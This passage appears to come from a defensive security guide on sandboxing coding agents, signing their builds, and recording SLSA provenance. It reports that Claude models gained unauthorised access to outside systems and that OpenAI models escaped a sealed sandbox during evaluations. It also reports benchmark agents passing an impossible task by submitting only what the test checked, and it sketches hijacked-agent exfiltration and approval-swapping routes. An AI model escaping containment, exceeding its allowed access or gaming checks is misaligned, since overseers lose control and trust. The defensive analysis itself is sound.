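NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three mandatory controls, which block connections to arbitrary network destinations, writes outside the project folder, and writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever those files are stored.

Writes outside the project are dangerous because some files there run automatically, such as the settings that a shell loads when it starts. A program that changes one of these files can run its own code later with all the developer's access. Configuration files need protection even inside the project, because they can contain commands that the agent software runs outside the sandbox. NVIDIA says only the user should change these files, by hand, and that the agent software shouldn't give the user the option to approve a change by the agent.

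NVIDIA recommends limits on reading files but doesn't require them. A program that reads a password file can do less harm if it has no network connection, although the agent may still pass the file's contents to its AI model. Blocking reads therefore makes sense, at least for folders that hold credentials.

To limit network access, a sandbox can remove the direct connection and send all traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that uses this design. File limits and network limits depend on each other. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, a hijacked agent without network limits could send private files to an attacker, and one without file limits could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

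The agent also needs an account with few privileges, because an agent with administrator rights could switch off the other limits. OpenAI's first Windows sandbox for Codex ran without administrator approval and restricted where commands could write. InfoQ (2026) reports that a later version creates separate Windows accounts during setup and runs the agent's commands under them. Firewall rules can then control those accounts' network access.

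Credentials are safest outside the sandbox. Willison quotes Anthropic's reasoning that if credentials never enter the sandbox, no user, attacker or model can steal them from it. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a sandbox for Macs that works this way. A small proxy on the Mac adds the login details to the agent's requests to its AI model, so the agent never sees those details. This protects the credential from theft but not from misuse, because the agent can still make any request the proxy accepts. NVIDIA therefore recommends short-lived credentials that cover only the current task.

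The last precaution is to discard the machine after the task. A sandbox that runs for months collects downloaded packages, old scripts and saved credentials, all useful to an attacker. NVIDIA suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding it regularly, for example every week. SideKernel starts a new virtual machine each time, but it gives the agent direct access to the project folder on the Mac, so any damage there remains. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a remedy, a Linux sandbox that can hold a program's file changes separately until someone accepts or discards them.

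### Why limits must cover child processes

The agent's own software can check a command such as `make test` before running it, but NVIDIA points out that the software cannot control the other programs the command starts.

The operating system can apply a limit to the first process and all its descendants. Claude Code's sandbox covers child processes this way on macOS and Linux. A test therefore cannot read a forbidden file, even if `make` started the test through several other programs.

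However, the sandbox covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's file-editing tools follow permission rules instead, while its hooks (commands that run automatically at certain events) and local servers that provide extra tools run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. A team can put all of these behind one boundary by running the whole of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

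Sandlock can also inspect the command line of each new program, but Wang and Zheng don't rely on this for containment, because hostile code can rename a tool or include its own version. They use the information to tighten other limits. For example, installing packages requires a network connection but running the tests may not, so Sandlock can remove network access for the rest of the run when the test runner starts.

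### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

The main technical difference between these options is whether the agent's code shares a kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine. Process sandboxes and ordinary containers share it, so a program that exploits a flaw in the kernel may take over the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the program would also have to break out of the virtual machine to do that.

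Wang and Zheng compare approximate start-up times for tools of each kind:

| Approach | Example | Kernel | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Process sandbox | Sandlock | Shared | 6 ms |
| Process sandbox | bubblewrap or firejail | Shared | 30 ms |
| Container | Docker without administrator rights | Shared | 300 ms |
| Container with an extra layer | gVisor | A separate program handles most requests to the kernel | 200 ms |
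| Small virtual machine (microVM) | Firecracker | Separate | 100 ms |

Wang and Zheng developed Sandlock and measured its speed on a single computer. Still, Firecracker starts faster than Docker in the table, which suggests that stronger isolation needn't be slower. A delay of 300 milliseconds per command would noticeably slow an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute, but a team can avoid most of it by keeping one container or virtual machine open for the whole task. NVIDIA considers the overhead of a virtual machine modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its AI model.

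Wang and Zheng themselves recommend a microVM for hostile code on a machine that several customers share. Anthropic uses gVisor for its website, a process sandbox for Claude Code on a user's machine, and a full virtual machine for Cowork, its desktop agent.

A process sandbox is probably enough for routine work on a project the team trusts. An agent that installs unfamiliar packages or reads a lot of text from strangers should run in a virtual machine. The virtual machine protects only the host, so if it contains the company's source code and has an open network connection, an attacker can steal the code without escaping.

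Many developers use none of these. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 38.2% of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox, and 51.5% had never tried one. The respondents came from Prasakis's network and university, and a third worked in security, so sandbox use among developers in general could well be lower. Current and former sandbox users complained most about network connections and about having to set up their tools again.

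### Short lists of folders and destinations

A sandbox still needs allowlists, but their entries are folders and network destinations instead of programs. For the billing project, they might be:

```
Writable folders:      the project folder
                       one temporary folder
Network destinations:  the AI model's service
                       the internal package registry
                       the team's Git server
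```

The 48 programs the agent compiled in the hypothetical day's log would have needed 48 new digest rules, but they need no new entries here. The network list also keeps the agent from bypassing the internal registry.

Real lists are longer. *Permission Denied*, a study of the downsides of such limits, used a fixed list of 205 domains adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web. The domains cover package registries, code hosting services, cloud providers and documentation. A list of that length is still manageable, and it doesn't grow as the agent writes more code.

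A short list can still be too broad. The 205 domains include public code hosts and whole families of addresses at large cloud companies, where anyone can store files. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks only the name of the requested site and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a download of a public library from an upload of private code to the same site. Sandlock can restrict requests by type and by part of the site, but for encrypted traffic it can do so only if the programs inside accept a certificate from the sandbox. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic redesigned some of its controls after failures along network routes it had permitted. Wherever possible, a team should use its own registry and Git server instead of a public site.

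NVIDIA suggests combining these lists with company-wide rules in four levels:

1. Block access to critical files outside the project, with no exceptions by users.
2. Let the agent read and write freely in the project, except for configuration files.
3. Allow specific operations that the work requires, such as reading one particular key.
4. Refuse everything else unless a person approves it.

NVIDIA also says each approval should apply only once. If a user permits a legitimate change to a startup file and the software saves that approval, a hijacked agent could later change the same file without the user's further consent.

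Some companies now manage these settings centrally. *GitHub Puts Guardrails on Copilot's Sandbox Inside JetBrains IDEs* (Smith, 2026) describes a public preview in which administrators control the GitHub agent's access to files, network destinations, developer tools and the Mac's password store. Developers can see the locked settings but can't change them. OpenAI's Codex has no network access by default. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox that is either read-only or limited to writing in the workspace. The company allows expected network destinations, blocks others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

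### What the limits cost

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much work agents can still do under such limits. Their benchmark, Boundary-Bench, adds restrictions to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. They tested 12 pairs of an AI model and a harness, which is the agent software around the model. Each pair attempted every task three times at each of three policy levels, for a total of 9,612 trials:

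- In the open level, the agent had administrator rights, a writable file system and an unrestricted network connection.
- In the non-root level, the agent lost its administrator rights but kept the open network and file system.
- In the strictest level, the agent could also reach only the 205 listed domains and the service for its own model. It could write only to its workspace, temporary folders and its own software's folders, and it had no way to gain extra privileges.

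All 12 pairs solved fewer tasks and cost more under the strictest policy:

| Model and harness | Success, open | Success, non-root | Success, strictest | Change in cost, open to strictest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29.2% |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | +18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | +33.0% |
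| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +34.8% |
| MiniMax M3, Terminus-2 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | +35.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | +23.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max, Terminus-2 | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | +34.4% |
| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | +46.9% |
| GLM-5.2, Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | +30.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16.0% |
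| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21.4% |

The success rate fell least for the pair with Grok 4.5, by 7.1 percentage points, and most for the pair with Claude Sonnet 5, by 18.3. Cost rose least for the pair with GPT-5.6 Luna, by 16.0%, and by far the most for the pair with Grok 4.5, by 167.3%. With only three trials per task, small differences between pairs mean little.

Most of the drop in task success came from removing administrator rights. Average success across the 12 pairs was about 74% at the open level, 61% at the non-root level and 59% at the strictest level. A team whose agent already runs in an ordinary account would therefore probably lose much less by adding file and network limits. The order of the levels may exaggerate this difference, because a task that had already failed without administrator rights could not fail again when network access was restricted.

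Seven tasks became impossible under the strictest policy. Six explicitly required the agent to write to a protected system location, and one needed a file from a site that wasn't on the list. Thirteen trials of that last task still passed because the agent submitted the expected number, which was all the test checked. On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

The agents rarely gave up. The share of trials that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. Davidovich and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the restrictions. The restrictions roughly tripled the median cost on both tasks, almost entirely because the agent built its own tools from source code or looked for substitute data.

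The agents didn't know about the policy and saw only ordinary error messages. Trials that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refusals, some of them triggered by installers that retry automatically. Telling an agent about the limits in advance might save some of that effort. When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a connection, the result includes the blocked site's name.

Flaws in the tests caused some of the measured loss. For five tasks, the test looked for a program only in the standard place, which an ordinary account couldn't use. After Davidovich and colleagues corrected these tests, the success rate on one task under the strictest policy rose from 0% to 80.6%. The table uses the original tests, so it slightly overstates the loss.

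A team can predict which tasks a strict policy will make harder. On 50 tasks, the benchmark's own reference solution still worked under the strictest policy, and the agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a new reference solution, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and the average cost rose to about 2.6 times its original level. Running the project's existing build and tests inside a new sandbox before the agent starts is an easy way to find similar problems.

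Boundary-Bench restricted the network, files and privileges but not which programs could run, so it does not show how much an execution allowlist would reduce agents' success. Agents could compile new tools in the workspace and use them at once, and they often succeeded because they did. A strict allowlist would have blocked those tools, so it would probably have reduced success further. The study also didn't measure how well its restrictions stop an attacker.

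### Checking where the boundary is

Sandboxes fail mainly when their boundaries aren't where their owners think they are. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which a misconfiguration had connected cybersecurity test environments to the open internet, although the models' instructions ruled out internet access. The Claude models in those environments gained unauthorised access to real outside systems.

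Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. It now asks its testing partners to verify a sandbox's isolation before every evaluation and to keep the keys for the AI model's service outside the environment.

Commands can also run unconfined on an ordinary laptop. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and doesn't work on native Windows. If a required component is missing, Claude Code normally runs commands without the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may request to run it again outside. Any rule that allows the command also approves this retry without a prompt, so a broad rule can cancel the sandbox's protection. Administrators can turn off these retries and prevent Claude Code from starting if the sandbox isn't available.

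Boundary-Bench checks for such problems before each trial by running three kinds of probe, which are small tests inside the sandbox. Direct probes attempt a forbidden action and should fail. Adversarial probes attempt the same action by a less direct route, such as from a child process, and should also fail. Enablement probes attempt a permitted action and should succeed. If a required probe gives the wrong result, the agent doesn't start and the benchmark replaces the sandbox.

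A team could adapt the procedure for the billing project:

1. Start the sandbox exactly as the agent will use it, with the same account and settings.
2. Try to write a harmless file outside the permitted folders and to change a copy of the agent's configuration file in its usual place. Both attempts should fail.
3. Try to read a dummy password file in a folder that the policy protects. This should fail.
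4. Try to contact a server that the team owns but has left off the list. This should fail.
5. Repeat these attempts from a test that `make test` starts, to check that child processes have the same limits.
6. Build the program, run its normal tests and install an approved package from the internal registry. These should succeed.
7. Delete the probe files. If any result was wrong, don't start the agent until someone has corrected the sandbox and all the probes give the right results.

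The sixth step matters because a sandbox with no working network would pass the fourth step even if its list of destinations were wrong. The probes also have to run where the agent's commands run. In Claude Code, commands the user types usually run outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to have Claude run the probes.

A blocked probe shows that the sandbox stopped that attempt, but the kernel or the proxy may still have an unknown flaw. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had used such a flaw to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. Live monitoring can catch some escapes that the probes don't anticipate, which is why Anthropic also asks its partners for a monitor that can stop a run.

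The limits apply only while a program runs in the sandbox. If the developer starts the agent's billing program from an ordinary terminal, the program has all of the developer's access. A team can prevent this during development by running every build inside the sandbox, but a finished program eventually has to leave the sandbox, and it must then pass the release gate before it can run in production.

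## Signing code that an agent has written

When the agent's billing program leaves the sandbox, the machines that will run it need a way to identify it. A signer rule takes less upkeep than adding a new digest for every release, but its security depends on what the company is willing to sign.

### How signing and checking work

Code signing uses two linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret. The public key can check signatures but can't make them:

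```
signature = Sign(private key, SHA-256(file))
result    = Verify(public key, SHA-256(file received), signature)
```

For the billing program, the process goes like this:

1. A certificate authority verifies the company's identity and issues a certificate, which links the company's name to its public key.
2. The signing tool computes the program's digest and signs it with the private key.
3. A separate timestamp authority adds a signed record of the time.
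4. The company distributes the program with the signature, certificate and timestamp.
5. The receiving machine computes the digest again and checks it against the signature.
6. The machine checks that it trusts the authority behind the certificate, that the certificate was valid at the time of signing, and that the authority hasn't revoked it.

The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and software makers, sets the rules for publicly trusted certificates. Its *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut their maximum life from 39 months to 460 days, effective March 2026. A program's signature can remain valid after the certificate expires, because the timestamp proves that the program was signed before then.

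Signed malware can outlast its certificate in the same way, so the authority has to revoke the certificate and choose the date from which the revocation applies. Suppose an attacker steals the company's key on 3 March and signs malware on 5 March, and the company notices on 20 March. If the revocation applies from 20 March, the malware still passes the check. If it applies from 5 March, the malware fails, but so does every genuine release the company signed after that date. A "hard" revocation applies from the start of the certificate's life and invalidates every signature made with it.

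Certificate authorities often choose the wrong revocation date. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,354 revoked certificates that attackers had used to sign timestamped files. For 322 of these certificates, the revocation date was later than the first abuse, which left 2,792 malicious files with valid signatures.

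Choosing a revocation date would be especially hard if the agent had signed all its builds with one key. If nobody knew when hostile text had first misled the agent, the company would probably need a hard revocation, which would invalidate the signatures on months of good builds along with the bad ones.

### What a replacement cost OpenAI

On 31 March 2026, a GitHub Actions workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of the hijacked npm package axios. The workflow had access to OpenAI's signing certificate and its credentials for notarisation, in which Apple scans software for malware before the developer distributes it. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the attacker probably didn't get the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran, but the company decided to replace the certificate anyway.

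OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm, reviewed everything Apple had notarised under the old certificate, and checked its published apps for unauthorised changes. It released new builds of ChatGPT Desktop, the Codex app, the command-line version of Codex, and the Atlas browser. All Mac users had to update by 8 May, after which older versions might stop working.

OpenAI announced the problem on 10 April but waited four weeks to revoke the certificate fully, because revoking it could have made macOS block new downloads and first launches of genuine OpenAI apps. In the meantime, OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new notarisations under the old certificate, so that macOS would block a fake app signed with it unless the user overrode the block.

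Five days after the deadline, OpenAI announced that it was replacing its certificates again. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how malware from another npm attack, Mini Shai-Hulud, reached two employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from source code repositories. Those repositories included signing certificates, and the attack exposed OpenAI's keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. The company began re-signing all its apps, and Mac users had to update again by 12 June.

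OpenAI found no malware signed in its name in either case. The harm was that it could no longer rely on the certificates.

OpenAI blamed the first incident on a workflow that didn't pin one of its components to an exact version and had no minimum age for new packages. The malicious axios releases were online for only a few hours, according to SecurityWeek, so a 24-hour delay would probably have kept them out. OpenAI was introducing such delays when the second attack came, but the two employees' devices didn't have them yet.

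These replacements also affect other companies that allow Codex on their Macs. An allowlist rule for the old certificate would not match the updated app. A rule for OpenAI's developer team would probably keep working, but it would also match anything an attacker signed with the exposed certificate. Santa doesn't check whether a certificate has been revoked, so a company using Santa would have to rely on macOS to block such a file.

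### Signed malware

A valid signature shows who vouched for a file. It does not show that the program is safe, that anyone reviewed its source code, or that the program was built from that code. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), a certificate identifies the publisher, not a particular piece of software. The Eclectic Light Company's *A brief history of code signing on Macs* (2025) notes that notarisation adds only a check for malware.

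Attackers sign a lot of malware. Among Windows files that at least three antivirus engines had flagged up to October 2024, Zhao and colleagues found 228,206 malware samples signed with publicly trusted certificates. Their headline total of 3.2 million signed malicious files overstates the problem for an allowlist, because 1.3 million had invalid signatures and most of the rest were unwanted programs such as adware.

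Attackers had used 11,797 certificates for these samples, and the authorities had revoked only 2,072 of them (17.6%). When Zhao and colleagues ran Microsoft's verification tool, including its revocation check, 91,346 samples (40%) still passed. Some will probably continue to pass indefinitely, because 3,789 of the unrevoked certificates can in practice no longer be revoked. The authority's certificate used to issue them had expired or become unusable.

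The collection offers some evidence of how attackers get signatures, but it can't show how likely a given signed program is to be malware, because it isn't a random sample of signed software. Zhao and colleagues identified the method for 536 certificates. In 238 cases, the attacker had stolen a publisher's key or gained access to its signing machine, and in the other 298, the attacker had obtained a certificate with a stolen or invented identity. Stolen keys were hard to notice because 78% of the stolen certificates were also still used to sign harmless software.

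Certificate authorities can be compromised too. Cybersecurity Help's *DigiCert breach leads to theft of code signing certs* reports that in April 2026 an attacker tricked support staff at DigiCert, a large authority, and stole 27 certificates that were later used to sign malware. In October, Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* disclosed that eight private keys at another authority had been compromised. Two of them belonged to services that issue code signing certificates, though Apple's software didn't trust those two.

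An allowlist should therefore list the specific publishers whose signatures it accepts. A rule that accepts any publicly trusted signature would have allowed much of this malware.

### Signing whatever the agent submits

Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a criminal group whose customers paid thousands of dollars to upload malware and get it back with a valid signature. The group got its certificates from Microsoft's signing service, very likely by using stolen identities. Each certificate was valid for only 72 hours, but the files signed with it could still be dangerous after that. Microsoft last saw two of the certificates more than seven weeks after they first appeared, and it revoked over a thousand in all.

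If a company signs anything its agent submits, an allowlist rule that trusts the company's signature will permit anything the agent makes. It will also permit anything an attacker can persuade the agent to submit, including a program downloaded from elsewhere.

Letting an agent have files signed is considerably more permissive than a compiler rule, because the signature works on every machine that trusts it, however the agent got the file. Storing the key in secure hardware makes no difference if the agent can send files to be signed, because it doesn't need a copy of the key.

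### Who should sign the agent's builds

The simplest policy is not to let the agent sign anything. A hijacked agent then has no signing key to steal or misuse, and production machines that require the company's signature won't run its builds. The agent can still test its programs in a sandbox, with a compiler rule if the machine has an allowlist, and this is enough for most development work.

On a Mac with an Apple processor, even this policy involves a kind of signature. The Eclectic Light Company's *Apple Silicon Macs will require signed code* (2020) quotes Apple's announcement that macOS would refuse to run native programs without a valid signature. But a locally generated "ad hoc" signature is enough, and the linker adds one automatically. In the Apple developer forum thread *Automatic code signing*, a developer who didn't remember signing anything found a program marked `adhoc,linker-signed`.

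This ad-hoc signature names no publisher, as with Anaconda's programs at Figma. According to Apple's manual for its signing tool, quoted in Rucker (2015), *codesign man page says "see documentation" about ad-hoc signing*, the signature "identifies exactly one instance of code". It is therefore about as useful to an allowlist as a digest, and anyone who changes the program can generate a new signature. If a Mac's software inventory lists the agent's builds as "signed", an assessor should find out who signed them.

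A team can also give the agent a separate signing identity that only test machines trust. This makes sense when the tests must run on several machines that enforce an allowlist, because one signer rule covers every new build. The signature also shows that the file hasn't changed on its way to the test machine. Microsoft says the signing certificate can come from the organisation's own internal certificate authority.

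The test machines will run anything the agent signs, so they need the same confinement as the agent. Production machines must also reject the test certificate. If the test and release certificates come from the same internal authority, and the production rule trusts every certificate from that authority, production machines will also accept test builds. The rule should name the release certificate, or the test certificate should come from a different authority.

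For production, the best choice is a release-signing service that the agent can't control:

1. The agent proposes a change, and a person approves that exact version of the source code.
2. A build service compiles the approved version and records the digest of the result.
3. The signing service fetches the program directly from the build service and computes the digest itself.
4. It checks that the digest matches the build record and that the record names the approved source.
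5. If both checks pass, it signs the program and logs which records it relied on.

The agent can start this process but can't substitute another file. The signature shows that the program passed the company's checks, which makes a signer rule useful on production machines. The drawbacks are slower releases and the risk that the service will sign a harmful change if a careless reviewer approves it.

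The signing service also becomes an attractive target. In the axios incident, OpenAI's workflow downloaded an outside package while it had access to signing credentials. A signing job should never install anything or run the program it is about to sign.

On Windows, the service can leave the approved programs unchanged and sign a catalog, a separate file that lists their digests. Microsoft notes that a company can use a catalog to add its own signature to another vendor's app without trusting everything that vendor signs. This would be a good way to approve particular versions of an agent's compilers and other fixed tools.

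### Hardware keys and Sigstore

The release service needs its own key. Since June 2023, the CA/Browser Forum has required hardware storage for the keys behind publicly trusted code-signing certificates. Its rules don't cover a company's internal certificate authority, but the same precaution makes sense there. An attacker can't simply copy a key out of the hardware, so stealing a source code repository would not expose it. But an attacker who takes over the signing service can use the key for as long as the access lasts.

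Sigstore, an open-source project, avoids long-lived keys altogether. When a release workflow signs a program:

1. The workflow's Sigstore software creates a new pair of keys in memory.
2. It sends the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, along with an identity token. This is a short-lived credential stating which workflow is running.
3. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate for that identity, valid for ten minutes according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.
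4. The software signs the program and discards the private key.
5. It records the program's digest, the signature and the certificate in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.

Anyone who later verifies the program checks its signature, the identity in the certificate, Sigstore's signature on that certificate, and the log entry.

| | Long-lived key in hardware | Sigstore certificate |
|---|---|---|
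| What the rule names | A publisher | A workflow or an account |
| How long signing access lasts | Up to 460 days for a public certificate | Ten minutes |
| What an attacker can misuse | The signing service | The workflow's identity token |
| How the company can spot misuse | From the service's own records | From the public log |
| How to reject a bad release | Revoke the certificate, which may affect good releases too | Block that digest, or stop trusting the identity |

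The rule must check the signer's identity, because Sigstore issues certificates to anyone with a suitable email account. A rule that accepts any valid Sigstore signature would accept almost anybody's software. The rule should name the company's release workflow as the trusted identity, and the agent should not be able to change that workflow without review. Otherwise the agent could change what the workflow signs under that identity.

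Sigstore suits packages and container images that a server checks before installing them. For programs on staff laptops, a conventional certificate is usually more practical because App Control and Santa already have rules for it. Sigstore's public log could reveal the names of private projects, but a company can run its own Sigstore service to avoid this.

The log helps only if somebody monitors it. Sigstore's *Security model* says that an attacker who compromises an identity may be able to get unauthorised certificates. These certificates are useless until they appear in the log, where the identity's owner can find them.

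*Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the build security specification project SLSA, describes a May 2026 attack of the same name, in which attackers got their code into the release workflow of TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries. The code took the workflow's identity token and published 84 malicious package files with valid Sigstore signatures. The signatures named the correct repository and workflow, so a check for the expected identity would have passed.

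The workflow runs that published the files had ended in failure. SLSA says that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. To prevent such an attack, it recommends a build service that keeps the signing identity out of reach of the code being built. With a coding agent, that code includes every test the agent has written, so a workflow that runs those tests should have no permission to request the token for signing releases.

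## Recording how an artifact was built

The release-signing service must check a record of where the billing program came from before signing it. That record can be provenance, a signed statement of which builder made an artifact, from which source and with which parameters. Any signed statement about an artifact is called an attestation, and other attestations record code reviews, test results or scans for known vulnerabilities.

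An ordinary code signature doesn't record what the signer meant by it. According to SLSA, the signer and verifier have to agree on the meaning beforehand and use a separate set of keys for each meaning, such as "our builder made this" or "this passed our tests". An attestation includes its meaning in the signed text, so one key can sign attestations with different meanings.

### The parts of an attestation

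SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is a public specification that grades how far people can trust provenance and source records. It recommends the format of in-toto, an open framework for securing the steps of software production. An in-toto attestation has four parts:

- The subject lists the artifacts that the statement is about, with their digests.
- The predicate type shows what kind of claim follows, such as build provenance.
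- The predicate is the claim itself.
- The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since.

The in-toto format lets anyone define new kinds of claim. SLSA's part is to define what a provenance claim must contain.

Because the subject includes a digest, each new version of the billing program needs new provenance. A digest rule on an allowlist also has to change with each version, but the builder records the new digest in the provenance automatically. The company only has to decide in advance which builder and source it trusts.

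### Provenance for the billing program

Suppose a build service compiles version 1.4 of the billing program. In simplified form and with invented values, the provenance might look like this:

```
subject                billing-1.4, sha256 9c41...
predicateType          SLSA provenance, version 1
buildType              company workflow, version 1
externalParameters     repository: company/billing
                       branch: main
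                       workflow: release
internalParameters     runner: linux-07
resolvedDependencies   company/billing at commit 7be2...
                       compiler image, sha256 51d0...
builder.id             company build service
invocationId           run 4182
startedOn              14:02:10
finishedOn             14:05:37
signature              made with the build service's key
```

The build type identifies the template for the build, so a verifier knows how to interpret the parameters. The person or agent requesting the build can choose the external parameters. A verifier must check these, because an attacker who can start a build can also set them. The builder sets the internal parameters, which are mainly useful for debugging.

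The resolved dependencies are the files that the builder fetched, including the exact commit (saved version of the source) that the main branch pointed to at the time. Recording the commit matters because the branch will point to a newer one by the next day. The invocation ID helps an investigator find the logs for this run.

GitLab's *SLSA provenance specification* describes provenance that lists the variables available during a build but replaces the value of any masked variable with a placeholder. A verifier can therefore see that a masked variable existed but can't check its value.

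SLSA advises builders to keep external parameters few and simple. If a builder accepted a list of commands as a parameter, the list might change with every build, and nobody could say which list was correct. A better design keeps the commands in a file in the repository and records only the file's location. An agent that can edit the repository can then propose changes to the build steps, so reviewers should read that file with particular care.

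### Checking provenance

Provenance has no effect until somebody checks it. The company first lists the builders it trusts, the key that each one signs with, and the highest SLSA level it accepts from each. This is an allowlist too, but it has one entry per builder instead of one per program. The check then goes as follows:

1. Verify the signature with a key on the list.
2. Compute the program's digest and compare it with the subject.
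3. Check that the predicate type is the expected kind of provenance.
4. Look up the builder's ID together with the key, to find out which level the company accepts from that builder.
5. Compare the repository, build type and external parameters with the expected values, and reject any parameter that isn't recognised.
6. If the company wants to go further, check the provenance of the dependencies.

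In the fourth step, the key and the ID have to match as a pair. Otherwise a less secure builder could sign a statement in the name of a more secure one.

For the billing program, these checks would catch several ways of getting the wrong code released:

| What happens | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| The agent uploads a program from its own workspace | No provenance |
| Somebody changes the program after the build | The digest doesn't match the subject |
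| The agent requests a build from its own copy of the repository | The wrong repository |
| The agent requests a build from a branch that nobody has reviewed | The wrong branch |
| The agent starts the debugging workflow instead of the release workflow | The wrong external parameter |
| Somebody edits the provenance to hide any of this | The signature is no longer valid |

A verifier can take its expected values from the first release and raise an alert when a later release differs, which SLSA calls trust on first use. That would be a poor choice if the agent made the first release. A written list of expected values is safer if the agent can't edit it. SLSA recommends that changes to the expected values require some form of authorisation, such as review by two people.

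### What each build level stops

SLSA grades builds from Level 0 to Level 3:

| Build level | What the builder has to do | What this stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produce provenance, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as releasing a commit that isn't in the shared repository | Anyone can forge the provenance |
| 2 | Run on a hosted service that generates and signs the provenance | Changes to the program or its provenance after the build | An attacker can interfere with the build itself |
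| 3 | Isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key away from the build steps | Interference during the build, and theft of the key | The source, a dependency or the builder's administrator may be malicious |

SLSA Level 0 has no requirements and is meant for development and test builds that run on the machine that made them, such as unit tests. Nearly all of the 48 programs that the agent compiled in the hypothetical day's log would belong at this level, and writing provenance for them would be of little use.

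The change from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for agents. SLSA's article on the TanStack attack explains that at Level 2 a consumer still has to trust every developer who can influence the build, whereas at Level 3 the consumer trusts the builder instead. If one of those developers is a coding agent, a consumer who relies on Level 2 is trusting the agent and whatever text it has read.

Level 3 has four main requirements for isolation. The builder must create a fresh environment for each build. Builds that run at the same time must not affect each other, even within one project. No build may put false entries in a cache that another build uses. The build steps, which the developer controls, must have no access to the key that signs the provenance.

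An SLSA build level covers only one build. The billing program can reach Level 3 even if its library for decimal arithmetic has no provenance. This is deliberate, because otherwise nobody could reach a level until every supplier had. Level 3 also permits builds to download files from the network and requires only a "best effort" at listing them. Teams therefore still need lock files, delays and an internal registry for packages.

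### Review and branch protection

Build provenance identifies the commit but doesn't show how it got into the repository. Version 1.2 of SLSA added the Source Track to cover this:

| Source level | What the repository's owner has to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the source in a version control system |
| 2 | Preserve the branch's history and record who changed it, when, and under which controls |
| 3 | Enforce the organisation's own rules for protected branches, such as passing tests |
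| 4 | Require two trusted persons to agree to every change on a protected branch |

The source control system, such as GitHub or GitLab, has to produce this record at the time of each change. The record covers only changes made after the owner turned the controls on. If an administrator switches off a rule to push one change through and then switches it back on, the record for that rule starts again from the next change.

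At SLSA Level 4, two humans have to review any change that an agent uploads, because SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. A common arrangement, in which the agent writes the code and one developer approves it, does not meet Level 4.

The record can also make a change look better reviewed than it was. If the agent works through a developer's account, the source control system will list the developer as the uploader, and approval by one colleague will be enough, even though the developer may never have read the code. Giving the agent a separate account avoids this confusion.

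SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from review in defined situations, and gives Dependabot as an example. The exemption requires that no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent seems a poor candidate for this exemption, because a single prompt or a hostile web page can change what it writes. SLSA also warns that someone who controls a robot's account as well as their own could use one account to approve changes from the other. The same risk arises when a developer can direct an agent that has permission to approve code.

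Approval must apply to the final version, so any commit the agent pushes after a reviewer has approved the change needs review too. This may be tedious when an agent keeps making small corrections, but without the rule an agent could get a harmless change approved and then replace it.

Organisations can add their own properties to the record if the names begin with `ORG_SOURCE_`. A team could use one to show that two humans had reviewed every change from an agent's account. Such a property might be useful because SLSA's list of source level values for verification summaries only covers levels 0 to 3, although the source track also has a Level 4. A team that wants to require Level 4 should check what its source control system writes in that field.

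### Verification summaries

The billing program now has provenance for its build, a record for its source and perhaps attestations for its dependencies. A production server would need a lot of information to check them all. Instead, a trusted verifier can check them once and sign a verification summary attestation (VSA).

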